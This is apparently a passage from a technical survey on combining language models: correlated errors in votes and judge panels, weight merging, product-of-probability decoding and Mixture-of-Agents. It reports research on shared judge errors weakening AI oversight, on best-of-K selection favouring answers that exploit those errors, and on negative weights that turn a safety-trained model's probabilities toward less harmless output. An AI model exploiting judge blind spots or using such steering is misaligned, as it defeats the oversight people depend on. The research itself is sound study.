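| None | 12.7 / 3.8 | 13.9 / 3.8 | 8.4 / 2.6 |
| Standard | 44.5 / 4.2 | 45.0 / 4.3 | 35.9 / 3.8 |
| Focal loss | 29.3 / 4.1 | 29.0 / 4.2 | 22.2 / 3.6 |
| GEM | 27.7 / 4.1 | 27.0 / 4.1 | 17.6 / 3.5 |
| TOFU | 21.2 / 4.0 | 21.3 / 4.1 | 16.1 / 3.5 |

TOFU keeps much of the variety that standard fine-tuning removes, but scores 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on quality. Self-BLEU mostly measures wording, but TOFU also produced the most distinct answers on NoveltyBench, which uses a trained classifier to determine whether answers really differ.

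On mathematics, the extra variety helps when a system takes many attempts at a problem, but not when it takes only one. With Qwen-2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, TOFU raised the share of problems solved in at least one attempt from 81.7 to 88.0 per cent, but the average success rate of a single attempt fell from 60.1 to 46.8 per cent.

Klypa and Cherednichenko did not go on to train the models with reinforcement learning, which could undo the gain. They also measured each model's variety separately, so the results don't show whether two models trained with TOFU would differ more from each other.

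## How shared errors limit the gain from combining models

Models from different developers often give similar answers to open-ended requests. On questions with one correct answer, similarity is harmful only when the models are wrong together. The more often this happens, the less a vote or an average can improve accuracy.

### Votes and averages

Suppose three models each answer 70 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 · 0.7² · 0.3 = 0.441), so it is right 78.4 per cent of the time. With nine such models, the majority would be right 90 per cent of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, describes this gain, which requires models that do better than chance. If three independent models are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is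 right only 35 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the three models share a misconception that makes them all fail on 20 per cent of the questions, and each errs independently on 12.5 per cent of the rest. Each model is still right 70 per cent of the time, but the majority is right only 76.6 per cent of the time. Adding more models with the same misconception cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80 per cent.

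A similar limit applies to averages of numerical estimates. Let every model's error have variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of N errors combines N variances with N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each:

(1/N²) · [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] = σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

As N grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks to zero and the first stays put. When ρ is positive, each error behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging cancels the private parts against one another, but the shared part is the same in every model, so it survives. Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the effective number of models, meaning how many independent ones would do equally well:

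N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

However many models there are, this never exceeds 1/ρ.

### Three forecasters that count as 1.2

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. These are older models, and newer ones may differ. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Averaging the three forecasts therefore leaves 0.77 + 0.23/3, or about 85 per cent, of one model's variance. That is a reduction of about 15 per cent, and the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. (Spiro's own figure of about 1.3 is what the formula gives for an unlimited number of such models.)

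All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The variance formula omits this shared bias, and averaging the models' outputs does not remove it.

The correlation of 0.77 partly reflects luck in the outcomes. If two perfect forecasters both give an event a 60 per cent chance, their errors are identical whatever happens, though neither has made a mistake. Luck probably does not explain all of the correlation, because Metaculus users had a mean squared error of 0.084 on the same questions, compared with 0.161 for the best model. The users could follow the news, while the models saw only each question and its background.

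### Measuring shared errors

For questions with a fixed answer, the simplest way to measure shared errors is to score each model 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then correlate two models' scores. This shows whether the models fail on the same questions, but not whether they give the same wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs matched 60 per cent of the time, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, with more options per question, pairs matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

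The study then used regression to separate the influences on this matching rate. Sharing a developer was associated with an increase of 2.2 points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second. Sharing an architecture, which the researchers could check only on the second leaderboard, was associated with an increase of 7.6 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than a pair of average accuracy on the first leaderboard, and 5 points more often on the second. Strong models are thus more likely to fail identically when they fail, but they also fail less often, which the matching rate does not take into account.

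Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare all of two models' answers and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option when each samples from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the rate expected if the models err independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each 90 per cent accurate on four-option questions would agree 81.3 per cent of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 85 per cent gives κ = 0.20. For two models that are each 50 per cent accurate, chance agreement is 33.3 per cent, and the same observed agreement gives κ = 0.78. After correcting for chance agreement in this way, Goel and colleagues also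 found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so neither covers current models.

### One model judging another

Developers often use one model to mark another's answers, and shared errors distort the marks. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and misses the other 20. If the two give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 20 questions that both miss, the judge marks 72 of the weaker model's answers correct instead of 60. A model stronger than its judge gets too low a score, because it loses credit wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found both distortions when the judge's answers served as the answer key. Scores were most inflated for models from the judge's own developer or family.

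A judge from another developer can still favour models that make similar mistakes to its own. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored 10 points higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

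### Panels of judges

Panels of judges have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on four tasks. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the likelier of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench, the better of two responses. The last column shows the estimated performance of a panel whose judges had the same individual error patterns but voted independently.

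| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the nine judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the effective number of independent judges was 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered this number to 1.94. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and when they all agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. That error rate must be measured directly because the effective number describes the variance of an average, not the reliability of a unanimous verdict.

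The correct label for the first three tasks was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. The annotators were divided on many items, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. But even on MNLI items where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

Pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Family made more difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling e-commerce data, where error correlations averaged 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every individual configuration, so a panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is low.

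Anyone who treats votes from models that share errors as separate observations will be overconfident. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones. The researchers repeatedly sampled 100 pairs of responses and found that 79 per cent of the samples gave a statistically significant result when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, compared with 52 per cent when they counted each pair as one observation.

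Disagreement within a panel can't reveal an error that all its judges share. If every judge gives long answers two points too many, their scores look the same as those of accurate judges rating long answers that are two points better. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this in general, so finding a shared error takes evidence from outside the panel, such as a program that checks answers. They also show that when a system generates K answers and keeps the one the panel scores highest, the selection favours answers that exploit the shared error. Their upper limit on the resulting overestimate grows with √(log K), so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises that limit by 73 per cent.

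### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on questions that lawyers had reviewed. The models ranged from Command R, a 2024 release, to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They answered at temperature 0 without internet access. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, the researchers compared a majority vote with the individual models:

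| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weakest model (Command R) | 0.577 |
| Average of the 15 models | 0.746 |
| Majority vote | 0.843 |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.905 |
| At least one model right | 0.984 |

When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models make the same errors, and that the models together contain far more knowledge than a vote can recover.

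The vote beat the average model by almost 10 points and did better than 11 of the 15 models, so it would help someone who did not know which model to trust. Fifteen models of average accuracy would have reached about 98 per cent by voting if their errors had been independent, and shared errors can explain why the vote fell so far short of that. The vote also lost to Gemini 3.1 Pro partly because the models differed in ability and each weak model's answer counted as much as the best one's.

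The share of questions that at least one model answered correctly, 98.4 per cent, is poor evidence that the models collectively knew the answers. If 15 models guessed independently and at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7 per cent of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

Some shared errors may also come from the questions themselves. All 15 models missed the same five questions. In two of these, the correct option was "both" or "none". A third depended on a document that the models had not received. The researchers classed one of the remaining two as ambiguous and the other as a matter of contested doctrine.

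Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 was grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they take this as a sign that capability matters more than developer. But two accurate models often agree just because both are right, an effect that Goel and colleagues' measure removes.

### Questions that every member gets wrong

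*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses β for the share of questions that every model in the combination gets wrong. A vote or a router can only pass on one of the models' answers, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. A synthesis that writes a new answer could in principle exceed this limit.

Pairwise correlations don't determine β. Take two groups of three models that answer 100 questions, with the mistakes divided evenly among the models:

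| Models wrong on a question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 questions | 40 questions |
| One | 60 questions | 30 questions |
| Two | 0 questions | 30 questions |
| All three | 10 questions | 0 questions |

Pairwise error correlation does not determine how well a perfect router or a majority vote would score. In both groups, each model is wrong on 30 questions and each pair is wrong together on 10, so every pairwise correlation is about 0.05. But β is 10 per cent in group A and zero in group B, so a perfect router would score 90 per cent with group A and 100 per cent with group B. A majority vote would score 90 per cent with group A and 70 per cent with group B.

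Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 17, or 5.2 per cent. Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 to 2.3 per cent. The shortfall was absent for pairs and grew with the size of the pool. That is what would happen if a small share of problems, π, defeats every model, while each model fails on the others independently with probability α₀:

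β = π + (1 − π) · α₀^N

As N grows, the second term approaches zero and π remains. In the earlier example with the shared misconception, π was 20 per cent. Seventeen problems is a small number, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. A wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail, and adding models would not fix that either.

Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all the models share, because among many models one is likely to guess right. In a set of 79 graduate-level science questions, Chen found none that every model missed in multiple-choice form. With the options removed, every model failed on 10 of the 79.

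β, the rate at which every member fails on the same question, can't be calculated from data on pairs of models, so designers have to count these shared failures in a graded sample. Small samples give imprecise estimates. Even if the members never all fail on the same question in a sample of 130, the true rate could be almost 3 per cent.

### Choosing members whose errors differ

If errors were independent, the best group of a given size would simply be the most accurate models, as Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. For correlated errors they propose a method based on mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A true-or-false question with no evidence either way has one bit of uncertainty. The method starts with the most informative model and keeps adding whichever one tells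 it most about the correct answer, given the answers it already has. If errors are equally common on true and false statements, the gain from adding model j to a group S is

I(Y; X_j) − I(X_j; X_S) + I(E_j; E_S)

Here Y is the correct answer, X is the models' answers, and E indicates whether those answers are wrong. The first term rewards accuracy, the second penalises repeating the group's answers, and the third rewards errors that follow the group's pattern.

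The third term prevents double counting. Suppose the group has one member that is right 70 per cent of the time. An exact copy of it adds no information, and the formula gives a gain of 0.12 − 1 + 0.88 = 0 bits. An independent model of the same accuracy gains 0.12 − 0.02 + 0 = 0.10 bits. Without the third term, the formula would penalise good models for agreeing even when they agree because they are right.

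Turkmen and colleagues tested this on 12 models and 4,183 medical exam questions, each of which they turned into one true and one false statement. They used 80 per cent of the statements to estimate the information terms and the rest as a test. These were the first four choices in one run, with each model's accuracy:

| Full method | Without the third term | Most accurate models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat (83.1%) | GPT-5-chat (83.1%) | GPT-5-chat |
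| GPT-4.1 (82.2%) | Llama-3.1-8B (66.0%) | GPT-4.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (77.4%) | GPT-4.1-nano (66.8%) | GPT-4o |
| Kimi-K2 (76.3%) | Claude 3.5 Haiku (70.7%) | GPT-4.1-mini |

The full method chose strong models from several developers. With five members, its average error was 16.3 per cent, against 17.0 for the five most accurate models. Without the third term, the method favoured weak models, and its error levelled off at about 17.3 per cent. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9 per cent of the statements in the run shown, so the full method's advantage over a single model was small.

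Chen's experiments also suggest choosing models of similar accuracy before seeking diversity. Across all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member on a hard set of exam questions. Chen instead chose six models of similar accuracy, whose errors had a correlation of 0.42. Votes among three of them beat votes among three samples of the single best model, whose errors had a correlation of 0.80, by an average of 2.7 points. On competition mathematics the gain was 2.0 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

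Selection can lower the correlation but seldom removes it. Turkmen and colleagues derive the lowest error that an unlimited number of equally correlated models could reach on true-or-false questions, even with the best possible rule for combining them:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

Here α is each model's accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that a model errs when a hidden, normally distributed score falls below a threshold. The correlation between these scores, ρ, is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. If ρ is 0.55, the average the researchers measured on the medical questions, models that are each 80 per cent accurate would still be wrong together 12.8 per cent of the time.

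In practice, adding members can raise the error. On a second set of exam questions, the selected group's error was 14.1 per cent with six members and about 17 per cent with all 13 models. The combination rule looks up which answer was usually correct for each pattern of votes, and 13 models can produce 8,192 patterns. The researchers had only 8,000 statements to learn from, so many patterns were rare or never appeared. A designer with a few hundred graded questions would have this problem with a much smaller group.

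## Combining models through their weights or token probabilities

Designers can also merge the members' weights or next-token probabilities, instead of counting votes on finished answers. Both methods suit members that share a base model but have different objectives, like those of the medical system. Both also let designers change the balance between the objectives after training.

### Averaging the weights

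A developer who wants one model to serve several objectives can train it on a weighted sum of their rewards, but every new weighting then needs another training run. Covering three rewards in steps of 0.1 takes 66 runs. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed training one model per reward from the same starting model and mixing the results. If θ_i stands for all the weights of member i, the merged model has the weights

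θ = Σ_i w_i · θ_i

where no w_i is negative and they add up to 1. Three training runs then give access to every weighting of three rewards. At w = (1, 0, 0) the merged model is simply the accurate member, and shifting some of the weight to the cautious member trades accuracy for caution by degrees. The designers test a range of mixtures on sample prompts and keep the one they prefer.

The method rests on two hypotheses. One is that a mixture scores at least as well on each reward R_k as the weighted average of its members' scores:

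R_k(Σ_i w_i · θ_i) ≥ Σ_i w_i · R_k(θ_i)

If the accurate model scores 0.4 for caution and the cautious model scores 0.8, an equal mixture of the two should score at least 0.6. The other hypothesis is that the mixtures are Pareto-optimal, meaning no model from the same kind of training could do better on one reward without doing worse on another.

Rame and colleagues compared merging with repeated training on mixed rewards, using LLaMA-7B with LoRA adapters and pairs of reward models. For summaries, one reward model judged completeness and the other factual accuracy. They measured the area between each method's trade-off curve and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news articles, merging scored 0.367 and repeated training scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. Merging therefore did about as well as repeated training, which takes much more compute.

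Some of these tests were easy because the reward models hardly conflicted. In several language tasks, they all judged whether an answer was adequate. A model that locates objects in images was a harder test, because training it on small objects made it worse on large ones. An equal mixture of specialists in small, medium and large objects performed only as well as the starting model, and training on the combined reward did no better.

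### Why the members need a shared starting point

Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks usually produces a network that performs poorly, because networks multiply weights together. For example, if a network with weights a and b outputs a · b · x, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both output x, but their average, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen et al., 2024) describes the same problem in attention layers, where reversing the signs of two matrices leaves a model's behaviour unchanged but spoils its average with another model.

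Now suppose both networks start at (1, 1), and training moves one to (1.2, 1) and the other to (1, 1.2). Each outputs 1.2x, and their average, (1.1, 1.1), outputs 1.21x. Researchers call it linear mode connectivity when performance holds up like this along the straight line between two sets of weights. Rame and colleagues attribute it to pretraining, which keeps fine-tuned models close together. Networks trained from scratch lack it, and no theory fully guarantees that fine-tuned models will have it.

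When a network's weights change slightly, its outputs change almost in proportion, so averaging the members' weights gives nearly the same result as averaging their logits. If the members differ only in a final linear layer, the results are identical. In an image-captioning test, Rame and colleagues found that averaging predictions worked better than averaging weights, but took twice as much computation to run.

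With LoRA, the merged weights are W + Σ w_i·B_i·A_i, so three adapters of rank 16 combine exactly into one of rank 48. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately gives a different result, because the product then also pairs one adapter's B with another's A.

### Where merging fails

Shi and colleagues prove that for some networks and rewards, no mixture of the members' weights gives the best policy (a model's probabilities over answers) for the combined reward. Their proof constructs such a case, so it rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show how often merging fails in practice. They add that even when a good mixture exists, its proportions may differ from the requested emphasis. For example, a designer who wants equal emphasis on accuracy and caution might need to merge the models at 0.7 and 0.3.

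Conflicting objectives make merging harder. *VC-Soup* (2026) reports that merging alone scored 1.624 for helpfulness but −0.01 for harmlessness, and that filtering the training data for consistent values before merging gave a better balance. Merging more models at equal weights also dilutes improvements that don't overlap. With four models, each contributes only a quarter of what it learned.

Adapters may merge less well than full models. *OrthAlign* (2025) describes an earlier study which found that LoRA-tuned weights line up less closely than fully fine-tuned ones. That study's method transforms the adapters into a shared space before merging them.

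Other proposals change the training or the mixing:

- *One Model for All* (2026) objects that rewarded soups never optimises all the objectives jointly, and trains a single controllable model instead.
- Bone Soups, a 2025 method that *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) summarises, keeps the merging but trains each member on a mixture of rewards.
- *Evolutionary Soups* itself lets the mixing depend on the prompt and the layer. Small gating networks combine the members' internal activity as the model runs, so the system no longer has the low running cost of one merged model.

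Each of these papers argues for its own method, and they don't settle which repair works best.

### Multiplying the members' probabilities

Shi and colleagues leave the members' weights alone and combine their probabilities, a method they call multi-objective decoding. It follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π_i(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_i(x, y)/β). As in DPO, a member's own probabilities can stand in for its reward:

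r_i(x, y) = β · log[π_i(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a constant for the prompt

Suppose the designers want the policy for the combined reward Σ w_i·r_i. Putting this sum into the same formula cancels β, and the constants disappear when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · Π_i [π_i(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]^(w_i)

If the w_i add up to 1, the reference model drops out, leaving

π*(y|x) ∝ Π_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i)

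This is a weighted geometric mean of the members' probabilities. We can check it with the accurate and cautious members trained at β = 1, which answered directly 86.4 and 46.2 per cent of the time, respectively. With equal weights their opposite rewards cancel, so the right policy is the reference model, which answers directly 70 per cent of the time. The geometric means are √(0.864 · 0.462) = 0.632 for a direct answer and √(0.136 · 0.538) = 0.270 for a referral. Normalising them gives a direct answer a probability of 0.632/(0.632 + 0.270), or 70 per cent. The arithmetic mean would be 66.3 per cent.

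The result is exact only if all the members started from the same reference model, used the same β and each reached the optimum for its own reward. If the cautious member trained with half the accurate member's β, its reward would count twice as much in the product. A designer who knows both β values can correct for this by changing the weight given to each member.

### What a product favours

Suppose that two members assign probabilities to three possible continuations of a reply to the patient:

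| | Take paracetamol | Ask a pharmacist about paracetamol | Take nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Member 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The unscaled geometric means are √0.07 = 0.265, √0.06 = 0.245 and √0.06 = 0.245. Dividing each by their sum, 0.754, gives the last row. The pharmacist option is well behind "take nothing" in the arithmetic mean but level with it in the geometric mean, because its probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 have the same product as 0.1 and 0.6, although their sum is much smaller. A high probability from one member does not fully offset a low probability from the other when the two are multiplied.

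In this example, "take paracetamol" still comes first. But suppose each member gives the other's top option a lower probability, so that member 1 gives (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) and member 2 gives (0.02, 0.30, 0.68). The arithmetic mean is unchanged at (0.40, 0.25, 0.35). The geometric mean becomes (0.26, 0.50, 0.24), which puts the second option well ahead because neither member gives it a very low probability. If one member gives an option a probability of exactly zero, the product is also zero and the option is eliminated.

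*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes products as consensus-seeking and arithmetic means as coverage-seeking. A system meant to show a range of views needs coverage, because a product suppresses any view that one member considers very unlikely. For a question with a correct answer, a product can cancel errors if the members make different ones. For example, two members might each give the right answer a probability of 0.6. If one gives 0.38 to wrong answer X and 0.02 to wrong answer Y, and the other does the reverse, the product (here a normalised geometric mean) raises the right answer to 0.77. If both give 0.38 to X and 0.02 to Y, the product leaves the right answer at 0.6. The arithmetic mean gives 0.6 in both cases.

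This is an example of a general limit. If a system samples its answer from the arithmetic mean of the members' probabilities over whole answers, its expected accuracy is the weighted average of the members' accuracies, so it can't be more accurate than the best member. A system that picks the most probable answer instead of sampling can exceed this limit, as a majority vote can.

Chan and colleagues compared the rules on pairs of models drawn from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4, and on pairs of prompts for one model. The tasks included arithmetic problems, database queries and sorting words. Multiplying the probabilities usually worked better than using the best single model or prompt, except on multiple-choice exam questions. Taking the lower of the two probabilities, an even stricter form of consensus, worked best overall.

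### Working one token at a time

The product formula applies to whole answers. Computing it exactly would require adding up the products for every possible answer, so Shi and colleagues apply it to each next token instead. A simple version multiplies the members' probabilities for each candidate token, rescales the products to add up to 1 and chooses a token. Rescaling at every step loses information about how well the members agree on later tokens.

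Suppose both members assign a probability of 0.5 to starting a reply with "Take" and 0.5 to starting it with "Ask". After "Ask", they assign the same probabilities to every continuation. After "Take", there are two possible continuations, to which one member assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.1 and 0.9. The token-level method starts with "Take" half the time, because both members give that word a probability of 0.5. The exact method uses the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each whole reply. This is 0.5 · √(0.9 · 0.1) = 0.15 for each of the two replies that start with "Take", or 0.3 in total, while the replies that start with "Ask" total 0.5. The exact method starts with "Take" 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 per cent, of the time.

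Chan and colleagues showed the problem on GPT-2 by combining two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The token-level product gave too much probability to bland completions such as "a great guy", whose opening words fit either prompt, and too little to "Carl Sagan". Across 200 completions, the whole-answer scores correlated at 0.958 with scores from a prompt that asked for someone who was both, while the token-level scores correlated at only 0.090.

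Their remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, builds several partial answers in parallel, each with a weight that shrinks whenever the members' next-token probabilities differ. Occasionally, the procedure drops low-weight answers and copies high-weight ones. In the example, the answers that start with "Take" would have their weights multiplied by 0.6 at the second word, which restores the exact proportions on average. The amount of computation grows with the number of partial answers, and the main experiments used ten.

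The token-level shortcut seems to do less harm when the members come from one starting model. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) trained members from Qwen3-0.6B and estimated what the exact product would have produced. For combinations of two, four and eight rewards, using the exact product instead of the token-level one changed the average reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations. In all six settings tested, the token-level product was closer than the exact product to a model trained directly on the combined reward. Members that stay close to a common reference model may seldom disagree as sharply as the physicist and author prompts do, but the experiments used one very small starting model and short responses.

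### Tests of combined decoding

Shi and colleagues reported the first results for multi-objective decoding in 2024, using models that are now old. They combined three models built from Llama-2-7B and trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Decoding with the models weighted equally achieved a combined reward 12.8 per cent higher than merging their parameters. Retraining on the mixed reward still gave a better trade-off between harmlessness and humour.

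Decoding can also combine models of different sizes, which merging can't. The researchers joined a 7-billion-parameter coding model to two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other on general feedback:

| Model or weighting (coding, safety, feedback) | Grade-school mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 33.0% | 41.7% |
| Safety model | 45.5% | 26.2% |
| Feedback model | 49.5% | 27.4% |
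| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 48.5% | 22.0% |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 44.0% | 45.1% |

Weighting the coding model heavily raised the coding score above that of any single member, though the mathematics score stayed below those of the two larger models. With equal weights, the coding score fell below that of the weakest member. Equal weighting, a sensible default, can therefore destroy a skill that only one member has.

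The weights on the models' token probabilities can also be negative, which creates a safety risk. Starting from Alpaca-7B, Shi and colleagues trained one model to give better answers and another to give safer ones. Changing the first model's weight from 1 to 5 and the second's from 0 to −4 lowered the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −14.88. Anyone who can run a model trained for safety can thus use its probabilities to steer another model the opposite way. Merging the two models' parameters with the same weights, 5 and −4, produced one word repeated over and over.

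Later work compares decoding with training on the combined reward, which is a stricter test than comparing it with merging. Hamidieh and colleagues combined a model rewarded for correct mathematics with one rewarded for short answers. Across three weightings, the combination came within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained model's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The better of the two models alone differed from the directly trained model by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

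Combining many members can weaken their effect. If four members' changes to the reference model's log probabilities are equally large and unrelated, their average is only half as large as each one, because 1/√4 is 0.5. Some training methods, including GRPO, rescale rewards so that a model trained directly on the combined reward moves about as far from the reference model as any single member. The plain product then stays too close to the reference model. Hamidieh and colleagues multiplied the combined change by a factor calculated from the overlap between members, and the product then recovered 83 to 100 per cent of the gain from direct training. For members trained with GRPO, though, using only the member with the largest weight did about as well.

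The product can get a good reward score without behaving like the trained model. When its members were trained with DPO, the product matched the reward but was closer to the trained model than the reference model was in only 13 of 32 cases, compared with all 32 when they were trained with GRPO.

In the same experiments, Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 members on rewards for features such as formality, readability and sentence length. The members' weight updates were almost unrelated, yet their changes in behaviour spanned only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. The gap varied with the rewards and with the responses used to measure it, but a designer still can't assume that 20 objectives, or 20 dissimilar sets of weights, will produce 20 distinct perspectives.

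*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also uses the combination during training. Its members share one model but have different short trained prefixes, one for each reward and another for responses that fail on any reward. The system adds up the reward members' logits and subtracts those of the failure member. On two sets of science questions, its overall score was higher than that of the best reward-mixing method by 17.8 points with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and by 0.6 points with Qwen2.5-3B. The paper reports a gain of 8.0 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but averaging its component scores gives a gain of about 2.6. Much of the 17.8-point gain came from following the required format. On the harder set of questions, 81 per cent of responses were correctly formatted, compared with 28 per cent for the best baseline, while accuracy was 33 per cent, compared with 31.

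### Choosing between the two methods

| | Merged weights | Combined token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per token | One model | Every member |
| Access needed | All the weights | Next-token probabilities |
| What members must share | Architecture and starting model | Vocabulary, unless the system works in bytes |
| Changing the balance | Compute a new mixture | Change a number for each request |
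| Signs of disagreement | None once merged | Available at every token |

Running the members in parallel removes most of the delay. Liang and colleagues process all their prefixes in one batch, so each token takes about as long as it would with a single model, but total computation and the memory needed for the text so far still grow with the number of members. Merging makes more sense for a service that answers millions of questions with the same balance of objectives. Combining the models during decoding works better for trying out different weightings, or for changing them by user, such as answering a frightened patient more cautiously than a pharmacist who asks the same question.

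A word that is one token for one model may be three for another. Chan and colleagues combine models with different vocabularies by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell the same text. This works for open models from different developers, but usually not for models available only through a company's interface, since few companies provide complete probabilities.

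Both methods produce one fluent answer that doesn't show the reader that the members disagreed. If the reply recommends asking a pharmacist, the reader can't tell that one member favoured paracetamol and the other favoured taking nothing. When the system combines probabilities, however, it can detect signs of disagreement as it generates the answer. If two members agree completely, the geometric means sum to 1 before rescaling. The sum was 0.75 in the first paracetamol example and 0.49 in the second, where the members objected more firmly. A designer could record this sum and flag the places where it drops, although some drops would reflect a choice between synonyms rather than a difference of opinion.

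## Voting, synthesis and trained coordinators

When a system's members are commercial models that return only text, designers can't merge their weights or multiply their probabilities. They can still use the finished answers by counting matching ones, choosing one, or having a model write a new answer from them. They can also train a coordinator, a model that decides which members work on a question and what each of them does.

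### Votes, selection and synthesis

A majority vote suits multiple-choice questions and calculations, where a program can easily check whether two answers are the same. With free text, the designers must decide which answers count as the same. Suppose five members advise the patient with the sore knee. Two say to take nothing, and three recommend paracetamol at three different doses. If the program treats each dose as a separate answer, "take nothing" wins with two votes, although most members favoured paracetamol. A vote also discards the reasons behind each answer.

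In selection, a judge model reads all the answers and picks the best one. The chosen answer keeps its reasons and warnings, but the patient sees nothing from the others, and the result can't be better than the best candidate.

In synthesis, an aggregator model reads all the answers and writes a new one. It can combine details from several members, but it can also drop a correct detail or add a mistake that no member made. The reader usually can't tell which member a statement came from.

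### Mixture-of-Agents

An influential synthesis method dates from June 2024, when Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arranged six open-weight models in layers. The procedure needs no training:

1. The six models, called proposers, answer the question independently.
2. The system puts all six answers into a prompt that asks for a single, better answer and warns that some of the material may be biased or wrong.
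3. Each of the six models responds to this prompt, which produces six revised answers.
4. One model, the aggregator, reads the question and the revised answers and writes the reply.

This takes 13 model calls. A two-layer version skips the third step and takes seven.

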